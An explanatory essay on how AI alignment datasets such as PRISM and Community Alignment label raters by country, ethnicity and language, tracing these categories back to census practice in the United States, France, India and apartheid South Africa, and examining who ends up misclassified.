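# How alignment datasets label people by country, ethnicity and language, and who is misclassified

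## What population labels are and how alignment uses them

A population label is a recorded value, such as "India", "Hispanic" or "Tamil", that places a person or a text in a group. Researchers attach these labels to much of the data they use to align artificial intelligence (AI) models with human values. A label may name a country, an ethnic group, a language or a locale, which combines a language and a region, such as en-IN for English in India. Sometimes the person supplies the label on a form, and sometimes a recruitment platform, a researcher or software assigns it. The label may not fit people who have moved, who belong to several groups or whose group is missing from the form. Developers may then train and test models on these people's judgments under that label.

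### Alignment and its data

Value alignment usually means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, which *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats as the common definition. This definition does not specify whose values count. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 articles and defined alignment as a continuing process between people and autonomous agents that includes balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. To align the large language models behind chatbots, developers collect people's reactions to model responses and adjust the model towards the responses people prefer.

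A preference dataset holds those reactions, and the people who supply them are called raters. In the simplest format, each record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Some datasets instead hold rankings, numerical ratings or written critiques. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating such records as ground truth, because raters judge under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

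PRISM is an unusually well documented example. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Project*, recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. The participants first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held conversations with some of 21 language models on subjects they chose, though the instructions for some conversations steered them towards values or controversial topics. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at every further turn. This produced 8,011 conversations, with every score linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The participants came from 75 countries of birth and 38 countries of residence, but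 48% of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and about 99% of the text is in English.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a newer and larger dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose among four responses at a time, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

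To turn choices into training material, developers commonly fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a number. The usual form is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, it sets the probability that a rater prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward. Training adjusts r to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. If raters split evenly, the fitted gap between the two rewards is 0; if 73% choose A, the gap is about 1. Only the gap has meaning, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. PRISM's scores can be used in the same procedure, because four answers with four different scores yield six pairs. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce responses with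 high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs.

The formula has no term for the rater. Suppose that 90% of one group and 20% of another prefer response A. A dataset with 60 raters from the first group and 40 from the second contains 62 choices for A, which gives a reward gap of about 0.49 in favour of A. With 40 raters from the first group and 60 from the second, A gets 48 choices and the gap becomes −0.08. The reward model now ranks B first, although neither group's preferences have changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends partly on how the collectors sampled their raters. Without labels, a developer cannot tell which of the two mixtures a dataset contains.

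A culture dataset labels its content, attributing each norm, fact, value or survey answer to a country or cultural group. *The Culture Within* (2026) introduces CultureLens, a dataset of 9,261 records built from online profiles of 75 countries. A language model split each profile into single norms. For each norm, it then wrote a scenario that does not name the country, an opposing norm, and two responses, one fitting each norm. *Whose Norms?* (2026) uses two similar collections, one with scenarios for 75 countries and the other for 149. These records are not tied to individual raters, so there is no rater whose country could be misreported. The risk is applying a norm to everyone in its country, and *The Culture Within* itself treats its norms as preferences that vary among a country's inhabitants.

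### Recruiting, training and scoring

Developers first use labels to decide whom to ask. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues opened separate recruitment studies in 33 countries. They offered no more than 100 places at a time in each, except in the United Kingdom and the United States, where they wanted samples that matched the census. They were responding to earlier feedback projects that drew on fewer places. In two of the projects they list, every rater lived in the United States, and in a third, every rater lived in the United Kingdom. The mix of participants seems to affect which models rank highest. In PRISM's ranking of 21 models, one rises seven places when only participants from Africa are counted, and another falls four when only Americans are. Some of this may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people reorder the top ten considerably, and PRISM has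 only 118 participants from Africa.

Labels also let a developer build a model for a particular group. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used Community Alignment to train five versions of one small language model, one for each country. A rater's country label determines which version learns from that person's choices. Each training example includes the rater's ethnicity, age group, gender, education and political leaning, along with a query, two responses, the rater's choice, and a rationale written by another model that explains the choice in terms of personality, values, morals and beliefs. They use "population" to mean a country-level group, and acknowledge that regions, languages and social classes differ within a country.

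Naming the group in the prompt takes fewer resources than training, but the evidence that it makes a model answer as the group would is mixed. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites work in which changing the country in the prompt changes the answers, but also work in which models told to imitate different sociodemographic groups gave nearly the same spread of answers for all of them. Even a change in the answers is weak evidence, because a model can respond to the word "Poland" with a stereotype of Poles.

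Evaluators also need labels to choose which people to compare a model with. Dey and colleagues compared their models' answers with those of respondents to the Pew Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey, which ask people in many countries about their opinions and values. For these questions they used the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If a country's respondents split 50%, 30% and 20% over three options and the model's answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, the distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 2. Across four such comparisons, covering personality, culture, values and morality, their models did 8.59% better on average than the best alternative.

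The same label can cover different people in training and in testing. In the full Community Alignment dataset, 69% of the raters in India are men, and all the raters had passed a screening for some English. The survey respondents who represent "India" in the test were recruited differently. Part of any gap between the model and the respondents could therefore come from differences between the two samples, and the score alone doesn't show how much comes from those differences and how much from a failure of the training.

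Researchers dispute how much a rater's country label helps to predict their judgments, and the answer may depend on whether they are rating travel recommendations or hate speech. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample in each of the same five countries, and compared their choices with the output of 21 models. The models' English responses matched only 41% of the human preference scores. On everyday prompts, preferences on the study's two broad value dimensions (tradition versus secular reason, and security versus self-expression) varied widely within each country but not significantly between countries. For harmful content, however, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* that a rater's cultural zone (a group of countries with similar survey answers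 and history) helps to predict safety ratings in six datasets, even after controlling for demographic traits such as age and gender.

### Operationalisation, proxies and three kinds of misclassification

To study culture, researchers need a rule that turns it into something they can record, called an operationalisation. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) operationalises cultural groups as countries, and notes that this is the norm in research on language processing and machine learning. The study uses answers from people in nine countries to an open question about what they consider most important in their culture. Respondents could therefore say what their culture consists of, but the study assigned each answer to a culture based on the respondent's country.

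An operationalisation often relies on a proxy, a recorded attribute that stands in for one that nobody recorded. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters, and found eight. These datasets record raters' country of birth, residence, longest residence or nationality instead of the culture they identify with. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used indicators such as language or immigration status because official statistics on ethnicity are limited or missing in India, France and Italy. They warned that these indicators may leave some groups underrepresented. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 320 papers that present cultural datasets and concluded that the field relies more on coarse proxies than on established frameworks from social science. They suggested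 that the field may be trading precision for scale.

Misclassification takes three forms:

- A *wrong entry* is a false value: a rater has moved from Chile to Spain, and the platform's profile still gives Chile.
- In a *proxy error* the value is true but does not indicate what the researcher uses it to indicate: a rater does live in Germany, but arrived last spring, and an analyst reads her answers as evidence of German norms.
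- With a *missing category* the scheme has no place for the person, whom the collector forces into another group, puts under "other" or drops: a form that allows one ethnic group meets someone with parents from two.

They need different remedies. Asking again can correct a wrong entry, but the newcomer to Germany will truthfully give the same answer every time. Helping someone who fits none of the scheme's categories requires changing the scheme.

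PRISM shows signs of at least two of these errors. Kirk and colleagues admitted only people whose Prolific profile showed the same country of birth and residence, because they did not want a sample weighted towards expatriates. But 179 participants (12%) gave two different countries in the survey. If the filter worked, either the profile or the survey answer was false or out of date for each of these people. Some analyses also lacked separate categories for Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants and grouped them under "Other", which Kirk and colleagues concede has little real-world meaning. Proxy errors in PRISM can't be counted in a comparable way, because that would require a record of what the proxy replaces.

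### One person, several labels

Kavitha, an invented example, was born in Sri Lanka to a Tamil-speaking family. She has lived in France for twenty years and holds a French passport. This month she is working in Singapore, where she writes to a chatbot in English.

| Attribute | Entry | People who share the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Sri Lanka | Everyone born there, including those who left long ago |
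| Nationality | France | French citizens, wherever they live |
| Country of residence | France | Everyone living in France, whatever their passport |
| Network address | Singapore | Everyone connecting from there, visitors included |
| Language of the text | English | Writers of English in any country |
| Family language | Tamil | Tamil speakers in Sri Lanka, India, Singapore and elsewhere |

Every entry is true. Her nationality and residence are both "France", but they place her in different groups, since a Sri Lankan citizen living in France would belong only to the residence group. The two languages don't identify a country, so a developer who needs one must add a rule for assigning it. A rule that assigns English to the United States, or Tamil to India because most Tamil speakers live there, would put her in a country where she has never lived.

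Whether one of these labels misclassifies her depends on what it is used for. A chatbot needs "Singapore" to give her the right emergency number, and guessing "Sri Lanka" would be dangerous. For a study of how childhood surroundings shape moral judgment, the right label is "Sri Lanka", and her network address is no use. All six labels may fail to show a developer which values she wants a chatbot to respect.

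Real recruitment rules would probably exclude her. PRISM's filter would reject her because her countries of birth and residence differ. If she were admitted anyway, like the 179, PRISM's regional analyses would count her under Asia because they use country of birth, while an analysis by residence would count her under Europe. PRISM has two participants who were born in Sri Lanka but none who live there. She lives in a country eligible for Community Alignment, but Zhang and colleagues required raters in France to be native speakers of French. If Tamil is her only native language, she does not qualify, and the model that Dey and colleagues trained for "France" used no data from residents like her.

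## How censuses created the categories

Many of the ethnic categories in AI datasets began as census categories. Governments create these categories for a purpose, such as dividing seats in a legislature or enforcing a law against discrimination. Officials list the groups and decide whether people choose their own group or have a relative or an official choose it for them. They also need rules for people who belong to more than one group and for tabulation, which turns individual answers into published totals.

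A change in any of these rules can move people between groups even if nothing about them has changed. The number of Americans counted as having two or more races rose from 9 million in the 2010 census to 33.8 million in 2020 (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). The US Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of this increase to changes in the question and in how it coded and processed the answers.

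### Race in the United States, from observation to self-identification

The first US census, in 1790, provided the population counts used to divide seats in the House of Representatives. For this purpose the Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population and left out "Indians not taxed", so officials had to separate free people from enslaved people. They also divided free people into white people and "all other free persons", which wasn't necessary for dividing seats. Free Black people and Native Americans who paid taxes both belonged in the second group. Assistants to the federal marshals filled in the returns house by house.

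For most of the next 170 years, enumerators decided a person's race, usually by looking. In *Shades of Citizenship* (2000), a comparison of the US and Brazilian censuses, Melissa Nobles argues that census-taking helped create the races it was supposed to count. The 1850 census added "mulatto", which Nobles traces to the influence of scientists who believed that Black and white people were separate species and wanted data on whether people of mixed descent lived shorter lives. In 1890, the instructions divided people of African descent by fractions of "blood": three-fourths or more for black, three-eighths to five-eighths for mulatto, one-fourth for quadroon, and one-eighth or any trace for octoroon. Enumerators had no way to observe these fractions. By 1930, the census had dropped the intermediate categories, and its instructions classified anyone with any Black ancestry as "Negro".

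Under US census rules, a woman with one Black great-grandparent and seven white ones should have been recorded as "octoroon" in 1890, "mulatto" in 1910 and "Negro" in 1930. An enumerator who did not know her ancestry would probably have recorded her as "white" each time.

The 1930 US census introduced "Mexican" as a race. The Mexican government and Mexican American organisations protested, and in 1940 enumerators went back to recording most Mexican Americans as white.

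Self-identification was largely a by-product of a new way of collecting census forms. In 1960, the Census Bureau mailed forms for householders to complete before an enumerator collected them, and in 1970 most households returned theirs by post. The bureau wanted to save money and reduce enumerators' errors, but the change also let people choose their own race, or that of relatives they lived with, from much the same list as before. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the bureau, argues in *What Is Your Race?* (2013) that today's categories still descend from an eighteenth-century division of humanity into five races, and recommends that the government gradually replace them.

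An observer's label can still be better for some questions. A landlord who discriminates acts on the race he perceives, which may differ from the tenant's own answer. Some people made this point to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets federal statistical standards, when it reviewed its rules on race. In the resulting standard, OMB (2024) nevertheless prefers self-report wherever possible. Where it isn't possible, agencies may ask someone who knows the person, copy the label from an existing record, or have an observer judge. For surveys, they must document which method they used.

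### The Hispanic question and the federal standard

In 1970, a census form that went to about 5% of households asked whether each person's origin was Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban, Central or South American, or other Spanish. Some residents of the central and southern United States who had no Latin American background wrongly ticked "Central or South American". The 1980 census asked every household a reworded question.

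In *Making Hispanics* (2014), G. Cristina Mora argues that three parties together created the new "Hispanic" category. Activists wanted figures to support claims for federal money, census officials wanted cooperation and a better count, and Spanish-language broadcasters wanted a national audience to sell to advertisers. Mexican Americans in Texas, Puerto Ricans in New York and Cubans in Florida had little history of organising as one group. Mora argues that the vagueness of "Hispanic" helped, because each party could use the word for its own purposes without settling what the people it described had in common.

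OMB standardized racial and ethnic categories across the government in 1977, largely because agencies needed consistent data to enforce civil rights laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) lists the original categories as four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate ethnic distinction between people of Hispanic origin and everyone else. The rule for a person of mixed background was to use the category that best matched "the individual's recognition in his community". The person's category therefore depended on how others saw them, even after the census had moved to self-identification.

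The 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method and separated Pacific Islanders from Asians. From the 2000 census onwards, respondents could select more than one race. OMB also considered a category for Arabs and Middle Easterners, but its supporters disagreed about who belonged in it, and OMB continued to define Middle Eastern and North African respondents as White.

Keeping Hispanic origin separate from race caused a problem that grew with each census. A respondent who had just answered "Hispanic" had to pick a race from a list without that option. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic, over 23 million, either gave no race or fell under "Some Other Race" alone. Congress requires the census and the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, to offer "Some Other Race", which OMB's standard did not otherwise allow. In 2020 the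 bureau counted 49.9 million people in this group, alone or with another race, most of them because the list lacked a category that fit. That made it the second-largest racial group in the country.

### What people answer when their category is absent

The 2024 standard replaces the two questions with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" Respondents may select several categories, and selecting only "Hispanic or Latino" counts as a complete answer. The standard also adds "Middle Eastern or North African" (MENA) as a seventh main category. Agencies must also collect more detailed groups within each category, such as Korean or Vietnamese under Asian, unless OMB grants an exemption.

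Much of the evidence for these changes comes from a test that the Census Bureau conducted in 2015 with about 1.2 million households. Bentley and Jones (2017) reported that about 70% of Hispanic respondents to a combined question selected only Hispanic. When race was a separate question, 27% of Hispanic respondents skipped it on paper, compared with only about 2% online, where the form prompted them once to answer.

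Half of the test forms had a MENA category. On the forms without it, about 85% of people who reported a MENA identity put it under White. When the category was available, nearly 80% used it. The results varied considerably by origin. The Iranian and Algerian figures below come from Bentley and Jones, and the others from OMB.

| Origin | Without a MENA category | With a MENA category |
|---|---|---|
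| Iranian | About 80% White | 85% MENA |
| Algerian | Over 96% White | Over 80% MENA |
| Armenian | 90.8% White | 79.0% White, 12.6% MENA |
| Sudanese | 98.4% Black | 87.2% Black, 8.0% MENA |
| Somali | 96.2% Black | 94.2% Black, 0.0% MENA |

The 85% figure is weak evidence that these respondents thought of themselves as white. Forms without the new category listed "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" as examples of White, while forms with it listed them under MENA. All the forms listed "Somali" as an example of Black. The test therefore measured people's responses to the examples as well as to the category names. Some people whose form included the MENA category did not choose it but identified as MENA in a later interview. Bentley and Jones suggested that the term was unfamiliar, the sample was small, and people with several backgrounds may report different ones on different occasions.

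The bureau also had to decide whom to count as MENA before testing the category. It collected 15 organisations' definitions of the region and included the countries that appeared in more than half of them. It then added 11 ethnic or regional groups, such as Kurdish and Amazigh, to the resulting 19 nationalities. The category excluded Afghans, Turks and Armenians. The 2024 standard lists Iranian as an example of MENA and Afghan as an example of Asian, although Iran and Afghanistan share a border and many people in both countries speak varieties of Persian.

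The estimated size of the Middle Eastern or North African population in the U.S. depends on how its members are identified. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, estimates 3.1 million people for 2024 based on reported ancestry alone. Adding birthplace, language, family relationships and race raises the estimate to 5.2 million, or 68% more.

A combined question may disadvantage other groups. Afro-Latino organisations feared that many of their members would select only "Hispanic or Latino" and disappear from the count of Black Americans. The 2015 test found no significant difference between the two formats, but in later interviews about half of the Afro-Latino participants selected only the Hispanic category, although they had selected both when recruited. These interviews are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the same person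 can answer similar questions differently. OMB has asked for more research.

Small changes in wording also affect how people answer. Bentley and Jones recommended adding a note that respondents may report more than one group. In later testing, the note substantially reduced the number of people who reported more than one, and OMB left it out.

### Coding and tabulation

Even when people identify themselves, the bureau still helps assign them to groups. The Census Bureau (2024) gives every written answer a numeric code, and its code list determines which category the answer counts towards. Under the 1997 rules, a person who writes "Lebanese" counts as White, whether or not she considers herself White.

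The way agencies tabulate answers can change a person's category again. Suppose a woman selects both "Black or African American" and "Hispanic or Latino" on the new form. OMB encourages agencies to use one or more of the first three methods below. The fourth is the usual practice in civil rights reporting, but the standard does not prescribe it.

| Method | Her group in the published totals |
|---|---|
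| Alone or in combination | Both groups, so that the percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Most frequent combinations | "Hispanic or Latino and Black or African American", if the agency lists it |
| Single mixed group | "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" |
| Usual civil rights reporting | "Hispanic or Latino" only |

She gives the same answer in every row. The third method groups her with people who may share neither of her backgrounds, and OMB warns that it can remove more than half of all Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders from their own category. If a dataset publishes only the final groups, its users cannot undo the choice of method.

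### The standard since 2025

The 2024 standard remains official policy, but the Trump administration has slowed its introduction. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that in 2025 OMB moved the deadline for changing federal forms from March 2029 to September 2029. On 27 March 2026, OMB gave agencies another year, until 28 March 2027, to submit their plans for the change, but kept the other deadlines.

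The 2027 American Community Survey was to be the first large survey to use the new question, and the bureau confirmed this as late as April 2026. But in a notice dated 11 May, it said it would keep the 1997 standard (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, 2026). Supporters of the new question objected that the government was discarding more than a decade of research. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's director, Russell Vought, opposes the 2024 standard because it regards finer categories as a more elaborate way to sort citizens by race, which it sees as the basis for racial preferences and racially drawn voting districts.

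In September the bureau went further and proposed removing race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count exists to apportion seats and should be "colorblind". The 1790 census was also meant to apportion seats, but it used racial categories. According to Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, the bureau also gives privacy and recent litigation as reasons for reconsidering such questions.

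Under the proposal, the bureau would keep race questions in the American Community Survey and could take more data from government records. Critics told Contreras that this would give officials more power to determine people's race. The bureau already combines records to assign race and ethnicity in some of its work, but the proposal does not specify whether that system would replace people's own answers in 2030.

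The public submitted nearly 150,000 comments before the consultation closed on 2 November. Most opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), though 45 House Republicans wrote in support. These comments come from people with strong views and do not measure public opinion. According to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, the bureau must send Congress the census topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later. Some federal agencies have already adopted the 2024 categories, so two official lists are in use. In data collected in 2026, an Egyptian American may be "White" in one federal survey and "Middle Eastern or North African" in another.

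### France and India

The French census has no question on race or ethnicity. A 1978 data protection law prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could not be based on ethnic origin or race, but researchers may use what the council called objective data, such as country of birth or former nationality. Defenders argue that official ethnic categories would divide citizens whom the constitution treats as equal. Opponents reply that the state cannot measure discrimination against ethnic groups without counting them.

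France does count immigrants, whom its statistical institute, INSEE, defines as residents born abroad without French nationality. The status is permanent, so Kavitha, who was born in Sri Lanka, remains an immigrant after acquiring French nationality. The census records her country of birth but not that her family speaks Tamil. A child of hers born in France would not be counted as an immigrant, and neither is a Black citizen from Martinique, which is part of France. Both may face the same discrimination as Kavitha, but no census category shows this. In 2025 INSEE added an optional question on where each person's parents were born, which will identify many children of immigrants but not the grandchildren of immigrants.

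India's census, by contrast, has moved towards recording more categories. British officials recorded caste in the first census of India, in 1871–72, and then every ten years until 1931. They needed one list for the whole subcontinent, but a caste name could refer to an occupation, a sect, a clan or a marriage group, and its rank could vary by district. In 1901 the census commissioner, Herbert Risley, tried to rank castes by social precedence, and caste associations petitioned for a higher position.

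Bernard Cohn, in *The Census, Social Structure and Objectification in South Asia* (1987), argues that the British census turned caste into an object that Indians could describe, compare and dispute. Nicholas Dirks extends the argument in *Castes of Mind* (2001). In his view, caste existed before British rule, but the British made it the single term for many kinds of identity and community. However, Norbert Peabody, in *Cents, Sense, Census* (2001), describes household lists from seventeenth-century Marwar, in what is now Rajasthan, that already recorded caste. Indian rulers had counted by caste before the British, though on a smaller scale and without one scheme for the whole subcontinent.

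After independence, India's census stopped recording most castes. It still counts the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, historically disadvantaged groups that the constitution entitles to reserved places in education, government jobs and legislatures. Membership depends on official lists for each state, so a caste may be listed in one state but not in its neighbour. Only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can belong to a Scheduled Caste. If a man from a listed caste becomes a Christian, the census no longer counts him in the category, though it still counts his brother who did not convert.

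A separate national survey in 2011 asked every household for its caste and accepted the answers as given. The government later told the Supreme Court that this had produced more than 4.6 million different names, compared with 4,147 castes in 1931. Respondents had given surnames, clans and subcastes, with many spellings. The government never published the caste totals, so the last full official ones are still those of 1931. On 30 April 2025 it announced that the next census would count all castes. This part of the census is officially scheduled for February 2027 in most of the country, with 1 March as the reference date, and earlier in snowbound regions.

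### From the census to the recruitment platform

Census categories reach AI data mainly through quotas. Suppose a researcher orders a "representative sample" of 300 Americans from a recruitment platform. The platform uses census figures to divide the population into cells by a few traits, typically age, sex and ethnicity. One cell might be Asian women aged 25 to 34. If a cell contains 1% of adults, it gets three of the 300 places, which the platform offers to participants whose profiles match. Kirk and colleagues used such samples for the British and American parts of PRISM.

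Researchers outside government have practical reasons to keep the official list, because categories of their own would have no official totals to match. A report carried by KRDO, a local US broadcaster, noted that government race questions set the standard for much other research and can affect how Americans classify themselves. Commercial research relies on them too. In *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026), the Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, warned that losing the census questions on race and ethnicity would "hobble" its industry.

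Such a sample can match the census exactly and still miss a whole group. Meguerditchian's estimates imply that between 0.9% and 1.5% of Americans are Middle Eastern or North African, or about 9 to 15 people in a sample of 1,000. The 1997 categories classify them as White, so the White quota can be filled without any of them. How many take part depends on who happens to use the platform.

Platforms also shorten the official list. The simplified ethnicity question that Prolific used in the early 2020s offered White, Black, Asian, Mixed and Other. A Mexican American may find that none of these fits, much as with the census race question, and may choose "White", "Mixed" or "Other". Quotas then match these answers to census totals, although the census used different questions and a different coding procedure.

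Census-based quotas for ethnicity or caste are not possible in every country. The French census has no ethnic totals, and current figures for most Indian castes do not yet exist. A sample described as nationally representative may therefore match the population by ethnicity in the United States but only by traits such as age, sex and region in France.

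## How classification affects the people classified

A census answer rarely changes the life of the person who gives it, because officials add it to a total that later affects whole districts or groups. But officials have used labels in other government records to decide which school a child could attend, whether to believe an asylum seeker and which parents to investigate for fraud. Errors in these labels are better documented than errors in AI datasets because the people affected appealed, sued or told journalists, and researchers could sometimes check one record against another.

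### Theories of classification

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) describe a classification system as a set of boxes that people put things into to do some kind of work. In an ideal system, the sorting follows a consistent principle and everything fits exactly one box. They examined systems for classifying diseases, nursing work and race, and found none that met these conditions.

Designers can make a classification seem complete by adding a box for whatever is left over. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists some names for this box, such as "none of the above", "don't know" and "not elsewhere specified". The box mixes people who have little in common. An answer coded as "incoherent" may come from someone with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of a minority language or a person who is tired of surveys. Designers often use a numerical rule to create the box. The official list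 of occupations for Australia and New Zealand had 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories for jobs that too few people held, which Star notes would include "prime minister".

Star also thinks the number of people in a category matters, because someone who is alone in it suffers alone, while 20 million people can become a social movement. The US census counted so many people under "Some Other Race" that the government redesigned the question.

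In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking calls people "moving targets" because learning how experts have classified them changes how they behave and see themselves, and the experts then have to revise the classification. He named this the looping effect. His main example is multiple personality, which a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. The first patients had two or three personalities, as their doctors expected. Therapists then encouraged patients to find more, and within a decade the average number was 17. Clinics, conferences and television talk shows spread the diagnosis along with the theory that early sexual abuse caused it, and patients began to recover memories of abuse.

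Hacking claims that people could live as a "multiple" in 1985 but not in 1955, with the expectations, therapists and meeting places that went with it. He does not claim that doctors invented these patients' unhappiness. He argues the same about high-functioning autism, although he has no doubt that people with those traits existed earlier. The category "Hispanic" likewise gave people already living in the United States a new way to organise and to answer forms.

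Philosophers have disputed how distinctive this effect is. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, in *Interactive Kinds* (2010), replies that classifications also change things that are unaware of being classified, such as animals that breeders select to fit a category. Hacking does not think the effect is always harmful. Schools use official criteria to find children with developmental problems and give them extra help, and those criteria then shape what it means to be autistic.

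*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, examines why states classify people. Scott writes that the premodern state knew little about its subjects' identity, wealth or whereabouts. Permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land surveys gave officials information they could compare across a whole territory. Scott calls this making society "legible", a process that requires simplification, so officials lose whatever they leave out. In an essay for Cato Unbound, he compares them to foresters who saw only timber in a forest that also supplied food, medicine and shelter.

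A simplified category can become accurate because the state enforces it. Scott argues that a label invented by a census taker or surveyor can come to organise daily life once schools, courts and police treat people according to it. Under a dictatorship, where people have no effective way to dispute how they are described, false records may eventually become true in practice.

Rogers Brubaker's *Ethnicity without groups* (2002) criticises scholars as much as officials for "groupism", the habit of treating ethnic groups, races and nations as uniform blocs with clear boundaries, interests and a will of their own. He reserves the word "group" for people who interact, recognise one another as members and can act together. A category is only a way of sorting people, and may never become a group. The US category "Asian", for example, covers Koreans and Afghans, who may have no dealings with each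 other. He recommends studying "groupness" as something that rises and falls, for instance during a war or a political campaign, and asking how it arose.

People can face racism whether or not they form a group. Bowker and Star report that many African American leaders opposed letting people choose several races on the US census because they feared losing data and resources that Black Americans needed. The leaders argued that discrimination against people with Black ancestry was real, regardless of the science of ancestry. This is compatible with Brubaker's view that racial categories have power even though races do not exist as bounded entities. A category may therefore be right for measuring discrimination but a poor guide to what the people in it value.

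### Race classification in South Africa

South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) required the Director of Census to classify everyone as white, "coloured" or "native", using forms from the 1951 census and other records. People counted as white if they obviously looked white or were generally accepted as white, unless they were generally accepted as coloured. They counted as native if they were, or were generally accepted as, members of an "aboriginal race or tribe of Africa", and as coloured if they were neither white nor native. The coloured category held about a million people, including many whose families had lived in South Africa for generations.

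Under apartheid, the system of racial rule that the National Party introduced after 1948, a person's racial class determined where they could live, work and go to school, whom they could have sex with and which ambulance could collect them. In their chapter on apartheid, Bowker and Star show that the system mixed two ways of sorting people. The state wanted categories with exact conditions for membership, so that each person would belong to one race permanently. But its officials judged people by how closely they resembled a typical member of a race, and could switch between the two approaches when it suited them.

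Officials used crude methods for doubtful cases. They put a pencil in a person's hair, and if it stayed there when the person bent over, they took that as evidence that the person was Black. They looked at faces in profile and felt earlobes, on the theory that Africans had softer ones. They asked people whether they ate porridge and whether they slept in a bed or on the floor, and they summoned relatives, employers and barbers. At one office, interviews took about twelve minutes on average, and others in the queue could hear the answers.

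By May 1956, officials had ruled on 18,469 objections to the race that a person claimed. They classified 1,182 of these people as white, 9,642 as coloured and 7,645 as Bantu, the official term for Black Africans. About 100,000 people applied for a different classification over the years, and few succeeded. The 1950 Act let people object at any time, but according to *Population Registration Act, 1950*, a 1956 amendment reduced this to 30 days. Appeals took fourteen months on average. In the meantime, a coloured family that claimed to be white could not send its children to a white school. Sending them to a coloured school would have been evidence against the claim, so some of these children studied by post.

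People who reached the courts did better. A 1967 review found that judges had upheld the classification board in only one of ten reported cases about the merits of a reclassification. This suggests that judges and the board often disagreed when applying the same law to the same person. It doesn't imply that 90% of the board's decisions were wrong, because people with strong cases and enough money were presumably more likely to appeal.

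Sandra Laing was born to parents the state had classified as white, but she had brown skin and curly hair. In 1966, when she was ten, her school expelled her and officials reclassified her as coloured. She could then live legally with her parents only if they registered her as a servant. After two years of appeals she was reclassified as white, but white schools were still unwilling to admit her because the other parents had objected to her appearance rather than her classification. As an adult she lived with a Black man and applied to be reclassified again so that they could live together legally.

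Bowker and Star use "torque" to mean the twisting of a person's life when it conflicts with their official category. In apartheid South Africa, officials classified one twin as coloured and the other as African. African schools turned away a light-skinned girl with African parents, and she couldn't attend a coloured school because she spoke only Sotho. The jazz musician Vic Wilkinson changed race five times as he married and moved house, until he and his Asian wife were both officially coloured and could live together with their children.

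The case also supports much of what Hacking and Scott say. Because acceptance by others counted as evidence, some coloured families in Cape Town began to speak English instead of Afrikaans, took jobs reserved for white people and joined white churches. Over time these habits made them white under the law. In Durban, white neighbours swore that David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, was generally accepted as white, and he received a white identity card. Parliament then changed the Act to make a person's own claim of descent count. People adapted to the definition and the state then revised it, much as in Hacking's loop, though here the people were trying to escape a category.

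Passbooks, which Black South Africans had to carry, could also contain false facts on paper like those Scott describes. Police arrested a man from Natal who could not read, accusing him of tearing pages out of his passbook. In fact, the printer had left out pages 33 to 48 and bound pages 49 to 64 twice. The man went to prison because he couldn't pay the fine, and afterwards he couldn't find work because of his criminal record. The conviction stood until the Supreme Court set it aside on appeal.

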